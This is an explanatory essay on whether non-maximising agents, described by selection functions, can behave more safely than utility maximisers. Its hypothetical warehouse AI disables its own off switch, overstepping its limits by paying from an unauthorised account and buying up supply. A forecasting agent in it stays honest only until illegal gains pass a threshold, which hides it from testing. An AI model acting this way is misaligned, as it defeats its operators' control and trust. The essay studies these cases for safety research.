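# Can agents that do not maximise utility behave safely in ways that maximisers cannot?

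## The dispute, and the ideas needed to follow it

Decision theory studies how agents, such as people, firms or computer programs, make choices. Its standard model is the utility maximiser, an agent that gives every possible outcome a number and picks whatever leads to the highest one. Much of the worry about advanced AI developed around this model, because a capable program that maximises a single number seems hard to switch off or control. Some researchers therefore describe agents using a more general set of rules, of which maximising is only one, and hope that some of the others lead to safer behaviour. Critics doubt that this helps, because they think a maximiser with the right utility function, or with less information, would mostly behave the same way as these other agents.

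### Options, outcomes and tasks

Suppose a commuter's options for getting to work are the bus, the bicycle and the car. The commuter cares about the time of arrival, so the outcomes are arriving early, on time or late. On an ordinary day, the bus or the bicycle gets the commuter to work on time, and the car gets them there early. A task is a function like this one, which assigns an outcome to each option. Roadworks change the task, so that the bus and the car get the commuter there late and only the bicycle gets them there on time.

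A utility function assigns a real number to each outcome. Suppose this commuter's numbers are 10 for on time, 8 for early and 0 for late. Argmax is the operation that scores every option by its outcome and returns the options with the top score. On the ordinary day it returns the bus and the bicycle, tied at 10, and during the roadworks it returns the bicycle alone. A maximiser always chooses from the set that argmax returns. (The set can be empty. If someone may name any whole number and receive that many pounds, no choice is best.)

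A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, so whether an agent counts as maximising one depends on how finely outcomes are described. A commuter who drives whatever the traffic does not appear to maximise utility if only arrival times count. But if "late, by car" and "late, by bus" are different outcomes, the same commuter is maximising a very simple function that rewards driving. Much of the later argument is about how far outcomes may be redescribed in this way.

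The outcome of an option is usually uncertain. Each option then leads to a lottery, which is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities, and the maximiser picks the option with the highest expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by probability. Suppose the bicycle has a puncture, so the commuter can only take the bus or the car. If the bus is on time nine days in ten, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, which beats the car's certain 8. If the bus is on time only seven days in ten, its expected utility is 7 and the commuter drives.

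### Where the numbers come from

It is not obvious that anyone's preferences should fit numbers at all. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which they must. They started from bare preferences between lotteries, with no numbers in sight, and imposed four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds one at least as good as the other, or finds them equally good.
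- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the probability goes to the same third lottery C in both cases.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

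Their theorem is that preferences obey all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. To find the commuter's utilities, we can give the best outcome (on time) the value 1 and the worst (late) the value 0. We then ask what chance of being on time, with lateness otherwise, the commuter would consider exactly as good as certainly arriving early. If the answer is 80%, arriving early has utility 0.8. Multiplying all three values by ten gives the earlier 10, 8 and 0, which represent the same preferences, because the function is fixed only up to a choice of zero and unit, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

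The theorem shows that the agent's preferences look as they would if it calculated utilities, but not that it actually calculates anything. It also does not limit what the agent values, so an agent that most wanted to obey orders to stop could satisfy every axiom. To conclude that an agent will resist shutdown, one must therefore add assumptions about its goals or circumstances to the axioms.

### Two ways of having no preference

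Completeness is the axiom that matters most for the proposals about shutdown. Understanding what it means to give it up requires distinguishing two states that feel alike.

Someone offered two identical mugs is indifferent between them. If a pound coin were taped to one, that person would prefer the mug with the coin. Someone choosing between a teaching job in their home town and a research job abroad might, after long thought, also prefer neither. But if the teaching salary rose by £100 a year, many people would still have no preference between the two jobs, even though they would prefer the improved teaching job to the original one. This lack of preference is called a preferential gap because it persists when one option is improved. Preferences with at least one such gap are incomplete.

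No single utility function can represent a gap. If the two jobs had equal utility, the improved teaching job would have more utility than the research job, and the person would have to prefer it. If they had unequal utility, the person would have preferred one of them from the start.

For an ordinary maximiser choosing among finitely many options, choosing an option that no other option beats is the same as choosing one that is at least as good as every alternative. These two rules differ when preferences have gaps. The person with the job offers can follow the first rule by taking either job, but cannot follow the second, since neither offer is at least as good as the other. Proposals that use incomplete preferences therefore rely on the first rule, which leaves the agent more freedom the more gaps it has. If no two options were comparable, the agent could choose any of them.

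### Which behaviour is at stake

The dispute is mainly about four kinds of safe behaviour, which we can illustrate with an imagined AI system that orders stock for a warehouse. First, the system accepts shutdown without seeking it, so it neither blocks nor provokes an operator's attempt to switch it off. Second, it optimises only mildly, so it orders enough stock and then stops, without buying up the region's supply to make a small risk of shortage even smaller. Third, it keeps to permitted actions, so it does not pay from an account that nobody authorised it to use, even when that would get the goods in sooner. Fourth, it defers to people, so it asks when it is unsure what they want and accepts correction.

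Suppose the system's utility function is 1 if the shelves are full at the end of the month and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is then the probability of full shelves. Suppose that probability is 93% if the operator can switch the system off and 95% if the system disables the switch. Argmax therefore selects disabling the switch, and would do so even if the difference were a millionth, because it ignores how much better the best option is. For the same reason, it selects the tenth backup shipment and the unauthorised account if they raise the probability at all. A manager's correction matters only to the extent that it changes the predicted probability of full shelves. All four kinds of behaviour can therefore come from a utility function that refers only to shelves, without malice or a wish to survive.

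Adding randomness to an agent's choices does not help much. A contributor to the forum discussion *Which of the standard alignment arguments do you think no longer hold* considered replacing argmax with softmax, which picks at random but gives each option a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The contributor argued that, for a superintelligent AI with a flawed utility function, the expected utility of staying on would be so much greater than that of shutting down that softmax would choose staying on almost every time. This holds only if the gap is large. With a gap of 20 units, the odds against shutting down are about 485 million to one, but with a gap of a tenth of a unit they are nearly even. Still, an agent is not necessarily safer because it isn't a maximiser.

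### Nardo's sequence and a reader's objection

The question became more specific in late 2023, when Cleo Nardo (2023) published *Game Theory without Argmax* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. The series set out a framework for modelling agents and their interactions that uses neither utility functions nor maximisation. Nardo wrote the opening posts during SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

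In *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 1]*, Nardo keeps the task and replaces argmax with any rule that takes a whole task and returns a set of options (called a selection function here). For example, the agent might accept anything at least as good as a fixed default, or anything within some margin of the best. Nardo suggests that agents of the first kind might be a safer way to build AI than maximisers if the default is well chosen. Nardo argues little further for safety, and spends most of the post arguing that the general form describes agents better.

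One of its examples is a robot whose every option leads to some state of the world. An observer knows that the robot is maximising something, but not whether it is counting paperclips or happy humans. On the usual account, the robot applies argmax and the observer is unsure of the task, because the task includes the robot's preferences. Nardo prefers to define the task as the mapping from options to states of the world, which the observer knows, so that the uncertainty is about the robot's rule. This lets an experimenter study the task and the rule separately, by putting the robot in different surroundings and watching what it picks. Whether the robot has a utility function becomes "an additional fact about the agent to be discovered".

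This seems a fair point about modelling. But both accounts predict the same choices, as Nardo remarks, so moving the preferences from the task to the rule does not change what the robot does. New behaviour can come only from rules that cannot be written as a utility function followed by argmax.

A reader challenged this point in a comment under the post, starting from a side issue about storage. Nardo had argued that with finitely many options and world-states, a computer can store a task in a finite number of bits, whereas a task with real-number payoffs would need infinitely many. The reader called this comparison unfair, replying that if the sets are finite, a utility function with a finite description can capture any behaviour, and that real numbers are needed only when there are infinitely many outcomes. The reader is right about storage, since the whole numbers from 1 to 100 are enough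 to rank 100 outcomes. The claim that a utility function can capture any behaviour is much stronger, and whether it holds depends on how much detail the outcomes include.

The reader then commented on the sequence as a whole, writing that maximisers of certain utility functions can show most of the behaviour supposedly impossible for maximisers. The reader was still waiting to learn which safety-relevant issue needed the more general theory, "particularly if you allow for informational constraints".

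Nardo's own treatment of permitted actions gives the objection some support. Suppose the commuter's employer bans bicycles during the roadworks. One way to apply the ban is to filter, running argmax first and then removing whatever is forbidden. Argmax returns only the bicycle, so the ban leaves the commuter with no option. The other way is to constrain, giving every forbidden option a payoff the agent would never accept unless it had to, before choosing. The commuter then takes the bus or the car and arrives late. People usually mean this second method when they talk of acting within limits, but a maximiser can follow it too, by assigning a utility of minus infinity to breaking the rule and maximising as before.

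The nearest thing to an answer is in *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 2]*, which is about several agents acting at once. Nardo shows there that when agents described by these general rules interact, their equilibria (the combinations of choices in which each agent's choice is acceptable by its own rule, given the others' choices) define another rule of the same kind. Two maximisers together need not amount to a maximiser. When a commenter asked whether this was trivial, the reply was that the mathematics was trivial but the definition was still justified, because describing agents by utility functions would lose the ability to combine them. In the first part, Nardo adds that neural networks do not start training as maximisers, so a theory of how they come to resemble maximisers has to cover the stages in between. Both are reasons to want the general theory, but neither is an example of a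 safe behaviour that a single maximiser could not show.

### The argument in four premises

Nardo does not lay the case out formally. Put in a form that the objection can get a grip on, it runs roughly like this:

1. General rules include patterns of choice that no maximiser shows, so long as the description of outcomes stays fixed.
2. Some of these patterns are safety-relevant.
3. No suitable utility function yields the same behaviour, even if its designer may describe outcomes in more detail.
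4. Limiting a maximiser's information does not yield it either.

If a single behaviour satisfies all four premises, then some safe behaviour is available only to agents that do not maximise utility. In the comment, the reader mainly disputes premises (3) and (4).

Premises (1) and (3) are different claims, though they can look alike. The commuter who always drives shows the difference. This pattern makes little sense as maximising if arrival times are the only outcomes, but perfect sense if the outcomes also include the means of travel. Premise (3) includes the word "suitable" because outcomes can always be redescribed in this way, and one can always write down a function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. Nardo acknowledges something close to this in a footnote to the second part, where he notes that any decision rule depends only on consequences once the choice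 itself counts as one of them. A function of that sort can be written for every agent, safe or dangerous, so it doesn't help someone trying to build a safe one.

"The same behaviour" might mean the same choice in every possible task, or only the same conduct in the respect that matters, such as leaving the off switch alone. Critics need only the second, weaker sense, so a maximiser that accepts shutdown supports their case even if it orders stock quite differently from the agent it replaces.

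The following sections test each premise. The first can be tested with theorems and counterexamples. The second also needs evidence about how non-maximising agents would behave and whether they would turn into maximisers. A critic of (3) and (4) has to give a specific maximiser, with a stated utility function or a stated limit on what it knows, and show that it behaves as required.

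## Agents described by selection functions

The first premise was that general rules allow patterns of choice that no maximiser shows. Checking it requires an exact definition of a rule. Nardo's definition comes from mathematical logic by way of economics and is based on higher-order functions, which take other functions as input. Argmax is an example, because it takes a whole task as input, and a task is a function.

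### Quantifiers and selection functions

Let X be the set of options and R the set of outcomes, so that a task is a function from X to R, or X→R for short. P(R) is the collection of all sets of outcomes, including the empty set, and P(X) is the collection of all sets of options. Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015), in *Higher-Order Decision Theory*, describe an agent by either of two kinds of higher-order function:

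- A quantifier has the type (X→R)→P(R). In words, it takes a function from options to outcomes and returns a set of outcomes, namely those the agent finds acceptable in that task.
- A selection function has the type (X→R)→P(X). It takes the same function and returns a set of options, namely those the agent may choose.

When the outcomes are numbers, max is a quantifier and argmax is a selection function. For a task p, argmax(p) is the set of options x such that p(x) ≥ p(x′) for every option x′, and max(p) contains only the value of p at those options. If we replace arrival times with utilities on the commuter's ordinary day, max returns 10.

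Selection functions include many rules besides utility maximisation. With five options and five outcomes there are 3,125 possible tasks, and for each task a selection function can return any of 32 sets of options. The number of selection functions therefore has over 4,700 digits. Only 541 of them maximise a utility function on the outcomes, because there are 541 ways to rank five outcomes with ties allowed. Most of the others are senseless, and some hardly describe agents at all. For example, a rule that returns the same options in every task is also a selection function, and Nardo uses such rules to model things that aren't agents.

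### One task under eight rules

Suppose the warehouse system also publishes a forecast of how many pallets of a product will sell next month. Retailers read it before they order, so the forecast affects sales.

| Forecast | Pallets sold | Permitted? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 30 | yes |
| 20 | 20 | yes |
| 30 | 20 | yes |
| 40 | 50 | no |
| 50 | 40 | no |

The lowest forecast makes retailers fear a shortage, and the two highest make the product look like a craze. The company considers forecasts above 30 hype and forbids them. Argmax, applied to sales, does not account for the ban and returns the forecast of 40.

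Satisficing is the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for something good enough. The first part of *Game Theory without Argmax* defines it with an anchor, a fixed option such as the default or one a human has approved. The agent may choose any option whose outcome is at least as good as the anchor's. If the anchor is the forecast of 10, which sells 30 pallets, the agent accepts forecasts of 10, 40 and 50.

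Hedges and colleagues define a slightly different version, in which the agent accepts any outcome within a fixed distance of an ideal option's outcome. If the ideal option is the forecast of 10, which leads to sales of 30 pallets, and the distance is 10 pallets, the agent accepts every forecast except 40, which leads to sales of 50 and so lands too far above 30. Rejecting an outcome for being too good seems odd, so from here on "satisficing" means the anchor version.

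The remaining rules also come from Hedges and colleagues. The second-best agent chooses like a diner who always orders the second most expensive wine, and here it forecasts 50. The averaging agent wants the outcome closest to the average of those available. The possible sales figures are 20, 30, 40 and 50, which average 35, so 30 and 40 tie and the agent may forecast 10 or 50. A variant averages over options instead. Two options lead to sales of 20, so that figure counts twice and the average is 32. This agent can only forecast 10.

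The honest agent maximises over legal options, so it forecasts 10. It is honest only in that it chooses legal options, since its forecast still frightens retailers into buying. A less scrupulous agent does the same unless some illegal option would bring in more than a threshold, and then it maximises over all options. With a threshold of 45 pallets it publishes the forbidden forecast of 40, and with a threshold of 60 it forecasts 10. Someone who tested this agent only on tasks with small illegal gains could not tell it from the honest one.

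Hedges and colleagues call an agent "safe" if it prefers the outcome that the most options lead to. They imagine a driver who likes three beaches equally and, fearing traffic jams, heads for the one with three highways to it. In the forecasting task, this agent chooses sales of 20 because two forecasts lead to that outcome. This sense of "safe" has little to do with AI safety, since a disaster that most options lead to would also count as safe. The agent's choice also depends on how we count options. If the system could print the forecast of 40 on white, blue or green paper, three options would lead to sales of 50, and the agent would switch to those.

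Finally, when options and outcomes are of the same kind, an agent can look for a fixpoint, an option x with p(x) = x. In this example, the only fixpoint is the forecast of 20, since no other forecast comes true. If a task has no fixpoint, the agent accepts any option.

| Rule | Forecasts it accepts | Resulting sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Argmax | 40 | 50 |
| Satisficing, anchor 10 | 10, 40 or 50 | 30, 50 or 40 |
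| Second-best | 50 | 40 |
| Closest to average | 10 or 50 | 30 or 40 |
| Honest | 10 | 30 |
| Honest unless the illegal gain exceeds 45 | 40 | 50 |
| "Safe" | 20 or 30 | 20 |
| Fixpoint | 20 | 20 |

An observer can seldom tell from a single task which rule an agent follows. A maximiser that wanted to sell exactly 40 pallets would forecast 50, just like the second-best agent. To tell them apart, the observer would have to change the sales figures and see what each agent does.

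### What a rule can depend on

A rule is total if it never returns the empty set. The second-best rule is not total, because it returns nothing when every option has the same outcome. Satisficing is total, because the anchor is always at least as good as itself. Suppose an agent is offered the chance to name any whole number and receive that many pounds. A satisficer can choose a number, but argmax returns nothing because there is no largest one.

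A quantifier can be total even when no available option leads to an acceptable outcome. Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2018), in *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games*, give the example of someone who considers a million dollars a good outcome but has no move that leads to it. They call a quantifier attainable if, in every task, at least one acceptable outcome results from some option. A quantifier is attainable exactly when there is a total selection function that picks only options with acceptable outcomes. Argmax is such a function for max whenever a maximum exists.

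Context-dependence matters more for the dispute. Max depends only on a task's image, the set of outcomes that at least one option leads to. A quantifier is context-independent if, like max, it gives the same result for any two tasks with the same image. Otherwise it is context-dependent.

The standard example of context-dependence is the fixpoint rule, with the real numbers as both options and outcomes. Every number is a fixpoint of the task p(x) = x, but only 0 is a fixpoint of p(x) = −x. Both tasks have the same image, all the real numbers. The rule's answers differ because they depend on which option leads to which outcome.

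No utility function on outcomes can reproduce this, because which of the available outcomes have the highest utility doesn't depend on how they arise. A context-dependent quantifier therefore never comes from maximising a utility function on outcomes as described, which is enough to establish premise (1). The honest agent is a more practical example. Suppose forecasting 10 led to sales of 50 pallets and forecasting 40 led to sales of 30. The possible sales figures would be the same as before, but the honest agent's best legal figure would rise from 30 to 50.

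Nardo calls a rule consequentialist if, within any one task, it gives the same verdict to options with the same outcome. The fixpoint rule is not consequentialist, since it accepts the forecast of 20 and rejects the forecast of 30 although both lead to sales of 20 pallets. A quantifier cannot record this difference. If we translate the fixpoint rule into a quantifier, the acceptable outcome is sales of 20 pallets, and translating that back into options makes both forecasts acceptable.

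The same loss occurs when Hedges and colleagues write the honest agent as a quantifier. If the forbidden forecast of 50 happened to lead to sales of 30 pallets, its outcome would match the best legal one. A quantifier describes only outcomes, so it would allow that forecast, and rules about conduct therefore need selection functions.

### From logic to economics

The word "quantifier" comes from logic, where "for all" and "there exists" are higher-order functions. Each takes a property, which assigns true or false to every object, and returns true or false. Escardó and Oliva (2010), in *Selection Functions, Bar Recursion and Backward Induction*, allowed values other than true and false, so a function's highest value, lowest value and integral also count as quantifiers. A selection function for "there exists" returns an object that has the property, if one exists. In this early version each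 function returned a single value, and versions that return sets came later.

Escardó and Oliva studied bar recursion, a technique that logicians use to extract computations from proofs, and showed that it generalises backward induction, the method of solving a game from its last move. In *Sequential Games and Optimal Strategies*, they illustrate backward induction with a driver who chooses a petrol station, knowing that its owner will then sell only the most expensive fuel there. The driver works out the highest fuel price at each station and goes where that price is lowest. A general way of combining selection functions, here one that minimises and one that maximises, carries out this calculation. It can also search for values that make a logical formula true.

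Hedges and Oliva, both computer scientists, applied the idea to economics with Evguenia Shprits, Viktor Winschel and Philipp Zahn. They argued that utility theory's completeness assumption is too strong, because people are sometimes undecided and a group may have no complete ranking even when all its members do. They also objected that people use rules of thumb, like the diner with the wine list, and care about how an outcome comes about. On this last point they cite the economist Amartya Sen, who traced it to Adam Smith's remark that people follow general rules against certain kinds of action.

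Selection functions easily handle incomplete preferences. In an example from Hedges and colleagues, an agent prefers A to B but cannot rank C against either. No single utility function represents these preferences, but the rule "choose an option if no available option is preferred to it" returns A and C without any change to the framework.

Sen had proposed two ways to account for concerns about conduct while keeping maximisation. One is to rewrite the outcomes, for instance by attaching a large penalty to money from crime. The other is to remove the impermissible actions and maximise over the rest. Sen was uneasy about the first because the resulting preferences "need not have any intuitive plausibility". Hedges and colleagues add that an analyst must rewrite the outcomes for each new problem and whenever social norms change. They consider the second too crude for someone who would break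 a rule if enough money were at stake.

They grant that choosing the second most expensive wine can be rewritten as someone's optimal choice, but object that this misdescribes how the choice was made. They also leave open which approach suits a given problem. Their case is therefore about explanation and convenience, and it gives no reason to think premise (3) is true.

### Finding a utility function in an agent

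Nardo applied this framework to AI safety with a few additions, including names for the two ways of writing down the paperclip robot's task. The account is "subjective" if the robot's preferences are in the task and "objective" if they are in the rule. The forecast table is objective in this sense because it lists pallets and includes no one's preferences.

On an objective account, an agent has the utility function v if, in every task, its rule selects exactly the options whose outcomes have the highest value under v. A single choice outside that set refutes the claim that the agent has v. But the refutation depends on how the observer has described the outcomes, and a critic can always ask for a finer description.

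Nardo also allows another rule to replace argmax in this definition, and the size of the utilities can then affect what the agent accepts. Suppose an agent accepts anything within 10 units of the best, and its utility is the number of pallets sold. It accepts the forecasts of 40 and 50, which sell 50 and 40 pallets. If we double all its utilities, the gap between those two grows to 20, and it accepts only the forecast of 40. Doubling a maximiser's utilities would not change what it chooses. A designer of an agent with this kind of slack would therefore have to get the size of its utilities right.

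### Filtering and constraining

Nardo's two ways of applying a ban are to filter the rule's choices after it has made them and to constrain the rule before it chooses. As with the commuter, they give different results in the forecasting task. Filtering argmax leaves no forecast, while constraining it gives a forecast of 10, the same as the honest agent's.

Filtering works better with satisficers. If the anchor is permitted, it always passes the filter, so the agent always has an option. Here the filter reduces the forecasts of 10, 40 and 50 to 10 alone. A designer could therefore add a ban to a satisficer without changing how it evaluates options. This is a practical advantage, though a maximiser that takes the ban into account from the start obeys it just as well.

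Constraining also has a limitation, because it needs an outcome so bad that the rule accepts it only when there is nothing else, and some rules have no such outcome. One example is the rule of an agent that accepts any option scoring above the average of all options. The permitted forecasts lead to sales of 30, 20 and 20 pallets, an average of about 23. With only these available, the agent would forecast 10, the only one above the average. If we leave the forbidden forecasts in the task and score each of them 0, the average falls to 14 and all three permitted forecasts beat it. The forbidden options still affect the choice even though the agent never takes them.

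Nardo left this problem as an exercise. Some readers suggested deleting the forbidden options before applying the rule, but a selection function for five options does not determine what the agent would do with three. That requires a separate rule for each set of options. Argmax and the above-average rule extend to other sets in an obvious way, but an arbitrary selection function does not.

The set of permitted options may also vary with the task. One rule then determines which options are permitted, and another selects from them. Nardo offers this as a simple model of one agent supervising another.

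### What the framework has done for AI safety

*Game Theory without Argmax* promises "some applications to AI safety" in its introduction, but the posts mostly offer suggestions. The clearest is about mild optimisation, which is meant to weaken Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it. Nardo's first post describes mild optimisation as replacing argmax with a less selective rule, which accepts every option that argmax accepts in each task, and possibly others.

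An agent's safety depends on which options its selection rule accepts and which of those it then takes, so being less selective does not by itself make it safer. The least selective rule accepts everything, and the satisficer in the forecasting task accepted both forbidden forecasts. A rule that returns a set of options does not specify which one the agent takes. Describing a quantiliser, which picks at random from the top fraction of options, therefore requires a rule that returns probabilities.

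Nardo also describes an agent that satisfices until a payoff of at least 100 comes within reach and then maximises. It resembles the agent that was honest below a threshold, and it shows that the framework can easily describe dangerous agents as well as safe ones. Nardo says the properties in the post correspond only "loosely" to what safety researchers care about. Neither of the first two posts proves that any kind of agent accepts shutdown, and neither tests a trained system.

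Little safety work has followed since. CyberCat Institute, a research group working in the same mathematical tradition, lists three posts under "AI safety", dated between December 2023 and March 2024. The theory has kept developing within mathematics and computer science. Oliva (2025), in *Non-deterministic and Stochastic Selection Functions*, presented joint work with Escardó on rules that choose at random, the extension that quantilisers require. A later talk, *Higher-Order Game Theory* (2025), covers selection functions with more general kinds of output, and *A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* (2025) uses selection functions as building blocks for games.

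Recent safety research that questions the standard model has mostly used approaches other than selection functions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) drops the assumption that preferences are complete, but its robot still chooses what to suggest by maximising an expected score. The survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) objects that the maximiser view assumes unlimited computing power, and presents alongside it a view of agency based on prediction.

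## Which choice patterns a utility function can produce

The honest forecaster defeats any utility function that may depend only on outcomes as described. A critic will want to let the function depend on more, and there are four usual choices. Take the claim that no maximiser would refuse to pay from the unauthorised account when paying from it makes full shelves more likely. Its truth varies with what the utility function may depend on:

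- Final outcomes: the function depends only on whether the shelves are full at the end of the month. The claim is true, because paying from the account has the higher expected utility.
- Outcomes plus the act: the function may also depend on which option produced the outcome. The claim is false, because the function can penalise using the account.
- Whole histories: the function may depend on everything that happened along the way. It can then penalise using the account only if a manager had earlier refused permission.
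- The whole task: the function may also depend on what the other options would have led to. It can then penalise using the account only when an authorised one would have filled the shelves too.

"A maximiser cannot do this" is therefore neither true nor false until someone says what the utility function may depend on.

### A complete count

The smallest interesting case has two options, a and b, each of which yields either 0 or 1, so there are four tasks. In the table, "a0" means taking a and receiving 0, and so on.

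| a pays | b pays | What the agent compares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | a0 with b0 |
| 1 | 0 | a1 with b0 |
| 1 | 1 | a1 with b1 |
| 0 | 1 | a0 with b1 |

A rule that always returns something can return a, b, or both in each of the four tasks, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 such rules.

Suppose first that utility depends only on the payoff. If a payoff of 1 has more utility than a payoff of 0, the agent takes the higher payoff, and if it has less, the agent takes the lower one. In both cases, the agent accepts either option when the payoffs are equal. If the two payoffs have the same utility, the agent always accepts either option. So only 3 of the 81 rules maximise a utility function of this kind.

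Now let utility depend on the option and the payoff together, so that a0, b0, a1 and b1 each get their own number. If we put them in a circle in that order, the neighbours are exactly the pairs that some task compares. As we go once round the circle, utility rises, falls or stays level at each of the four steps, and it must return to its starting value. A rise at one step therefore requires a fall at another, and vice versa. Any pattern with both a rise and a fall is possible, because we can choose the sizes of the steps so that they cancel.

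There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 patterns with no downward step and 16 with no upward step. The pattern that stays level throughout is in both groups and is possible, so each group contains 15 impossible patterns. That eliminates 30 of the 81 rules and leaves 51.

If utility may vary with the task, a utility function can produce all 81 rules. In each task, the function can give 1 to the options the rule accepts and 0 to the rest.

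The fixpoint rule is one of the 48 rules that we gain by including the option. Hedges and colleagues illustrate it with a contest judge who wants to vote for whoever wins. If contestant A will win however the judge votes, the judge votes for A. A utility function over winners alone cannot produce this choice, because A wins either way and both votes are equally good. A function of both the vote and the winner can produce it by giving 1 when they match and 0 when they don't. If no vote would match the winner, both votes score 0 and the judge accepts either, as the rule requires.

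Hedges and colleagues grant that a utility function can model this judge, but they object that the economist must first work out who would win and then give the judge a choice between 1 and 0. This objection seems too strong, because "1 for a match" is the same function in every task, and whoever writes it down doesn't need to know how anyone else will vote.

The same goes for the two forecasters in the last section. For the honest one, utility can equal sales after a legal forecast and be lower after an illegal forecast than after any legal one. For the less scrupulous one, utility can also equal sales after an illegal forecast that sells more than the threshold. Both functions need rewriting when the law changes, but not when the sales figures change.

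A fixed utility function still cannot produce some rules, such as "pick a when both options have the same payoff, otherwise pick b". This rule requires a0 to have higher utility than b0, b0 than a1, a1 than b1, and b1 than a0. That is impossible, because a0 would need higher utility than itself. Only a utility function that varies with the task can produce this rule.

That rule is artificial, but the same argument excludes a satisficer whose anchor is a. This agent accepts both options unless b pays less than a, so three of its steps are level and one is not. No agent that maximises a utility function over options and payoffs accepts exactly the same options. The satisficer still has to take one of the options it accepts, however, and if it always takes the anchor, or always takes the higher payoff, it behaves as a maximiser would.

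### Tests that use only choices

Counting soon becomes impractical as the number of options grows, so economists directly test an agent's choices from menus, meaning sets of available things. These tests apply to the context-independent rules of the last section, which depend only on the set of available outcomes.

The simplest test is Amartya Sen's contraction property, which he called alpha. An agent that chooses an option from a menu must still choose it when other options are removed. Similarly, the tallest child in a school is also the tallest in their class.

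The weak axiom of revealed preference is stricter. If an agent chooses x from some menu that contains y, then whenever it chooses y from a menu that contains x, it must choose x as well. In 1959 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that a rule that returns something from every finite menu satisfies the weak axiom exactly when it chooses the top-ranked options in each menu according to some complete and transitive ranking. With finitely many outcomes, we can number the places in the ranking from the bottom up and use the numbers as utilities.

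The diner who orders the second most expensive wine fails both tests. The diner orders the £20 wine from a list with wines at £10, £20 and £30. If the £30 wine runs out, the diner switches to the £10 wine, even though the £20 wine is still available. We would not notice this pattern if the list only ever had two wines, because the diner would look like someone who prefers cheap wine.

Letting utility depend on the wine's name as well as its price does not help. Suppose the Merlot costs £10, the Rioja £20 and the Chablis £30, so the diner orders the Rioja. If the Chablis falls to £5, the diner orders the Merlot, although the prices of the Merlot and the Rioja have not changed. To produce both choices, the utility function would have to depend on the whole price list.

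Preferential gaps cause a less obvious failure. The person with two job offers would accept either the teaching job or the research job. If the school also offers the same teaching job with £100 more pay, the person would accept the better-paid teaching job or the research job, but not the original teaching job. This satisfies the contraction property, because any job chosen from the longer list is also chosen from the shorter one if it appears there. It violates the weak axiom, because the person chose the original teaching job when the research job was available, and now chooses the research job while rejecting the original teaching job.

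As the first section showed, no single number per job can represent such a gap. Two numbers per job can, if the person accepts any job unless another scores higher on one number and at least as high on the other. For example, one number could score closeness to home and pay, and the other career prospects. A proposal for agents that accept shutdown, discussed later, relies on such gaps between histories of different lengths.

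As with the satisficer, an observer may not be able to tell the difference, because someone who always takes the research job makes the same choices as someone who likes it best.

### When one concern always comes first

Passing the weak axiom guarantees a ranking, but with infinitely many outcomes the ranking may not have a utility function. The standard example is a lexicographic preference, which orders outcomes the way a dictionary orders words. Suppose a safety officer ranks the warehouse's plans by risk of injury and considers deliveries only when two plans are equally risky. This ranking is complete and transitive.

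If there are only finitely many possibilities, a utility function can represent a strict priority for avoiding injuries over delivering pallets. For example, if the officer counts injuries in whole numbers and no plan delivers more than 999 pallets, utility can be the number of pallets minus 1,000 for each injury. No delivery then makes up for one more injury.

If the risk can be any real number between 0 and 1, no utility function can produce this pattern, as the economist Gerard Debreu showed in 1954. At each level of risk, a plan that delivers the goods must have a higher utility than one that does not, so there is an interval between the two numbers. Intervals for different levels of risk cannot overlap, because both plans at the lower risk rank above both plans at the higher risk. Every interval contains a fraction, so each level of risk would have a fraction of its own, which is impossible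 because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions.

Probabilities create this problem even when there are few outcomes. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes an agent that considers any chance of a particular disaster, however small, worse than any lottery without it. This agent violates continuity, the axiom that some mixture of the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as an outcome ranked between them. Mixing any chance of disaster into the best outcome makes it worse than every safe alternative, so no mixture can equal a safe outcome in between.

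Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that an agent that satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, but not necessarily continuity, can be described by a list of utilities compared in dictionary order. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two utilities are enough when there is only one kind of disaster. The agent prefers the option with the higher probability of avoiding disaster and, if those probabilities are equal, the option with the higher expected utility given that disaster is avoided.

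A lexicographic agent behaves differently from a maximiser that gives disaster a utility of minus infinity, the method suggested earlier for bans. For that maximiser, a plan with a one-in-a-million risk of disaster and a plan with a 50% risk both have an expected utility of minus infinity, so it is indifferent between them. If every available plan carries some risk, the maximiser is indifferent between all of them, while the lexicographic agent chooses the safest.

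A large finite penalty for disaster works better than an infinite one. Suppose that the risks of any two plans are either equal or at least one in a million apart, and that everything else the agent cares about is worth between 0 and 100 points. A penalty of more than 100 million points then produces the same choices as the lexicographic rule. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. But no finite penalty works in every environment, because another environment may contain plans whose risks differ by less.

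The lexicographic form may also add little safety. The warehouse system from the first section would disable its off switch for a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of full shelves. A lexicographic agent would give up any quantity of goods for an equally small reduction in risk. It optimises its first concern just as relentlessly, so its safety depends on that concern being specified correctly. Shakerinava and colleagues consider such goals appropriate only where the objectives cannot be traded off, which they think may be uncommon in practice.

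### Rewards added up step by step

Reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error, usually uses a much narrower kind of utility function. The agent receives a numerical reward at each step and learns a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) that maximises the expected total. Later rewards usually count for less, because they are multiplied by a discount factor for each step of delay. The reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state.

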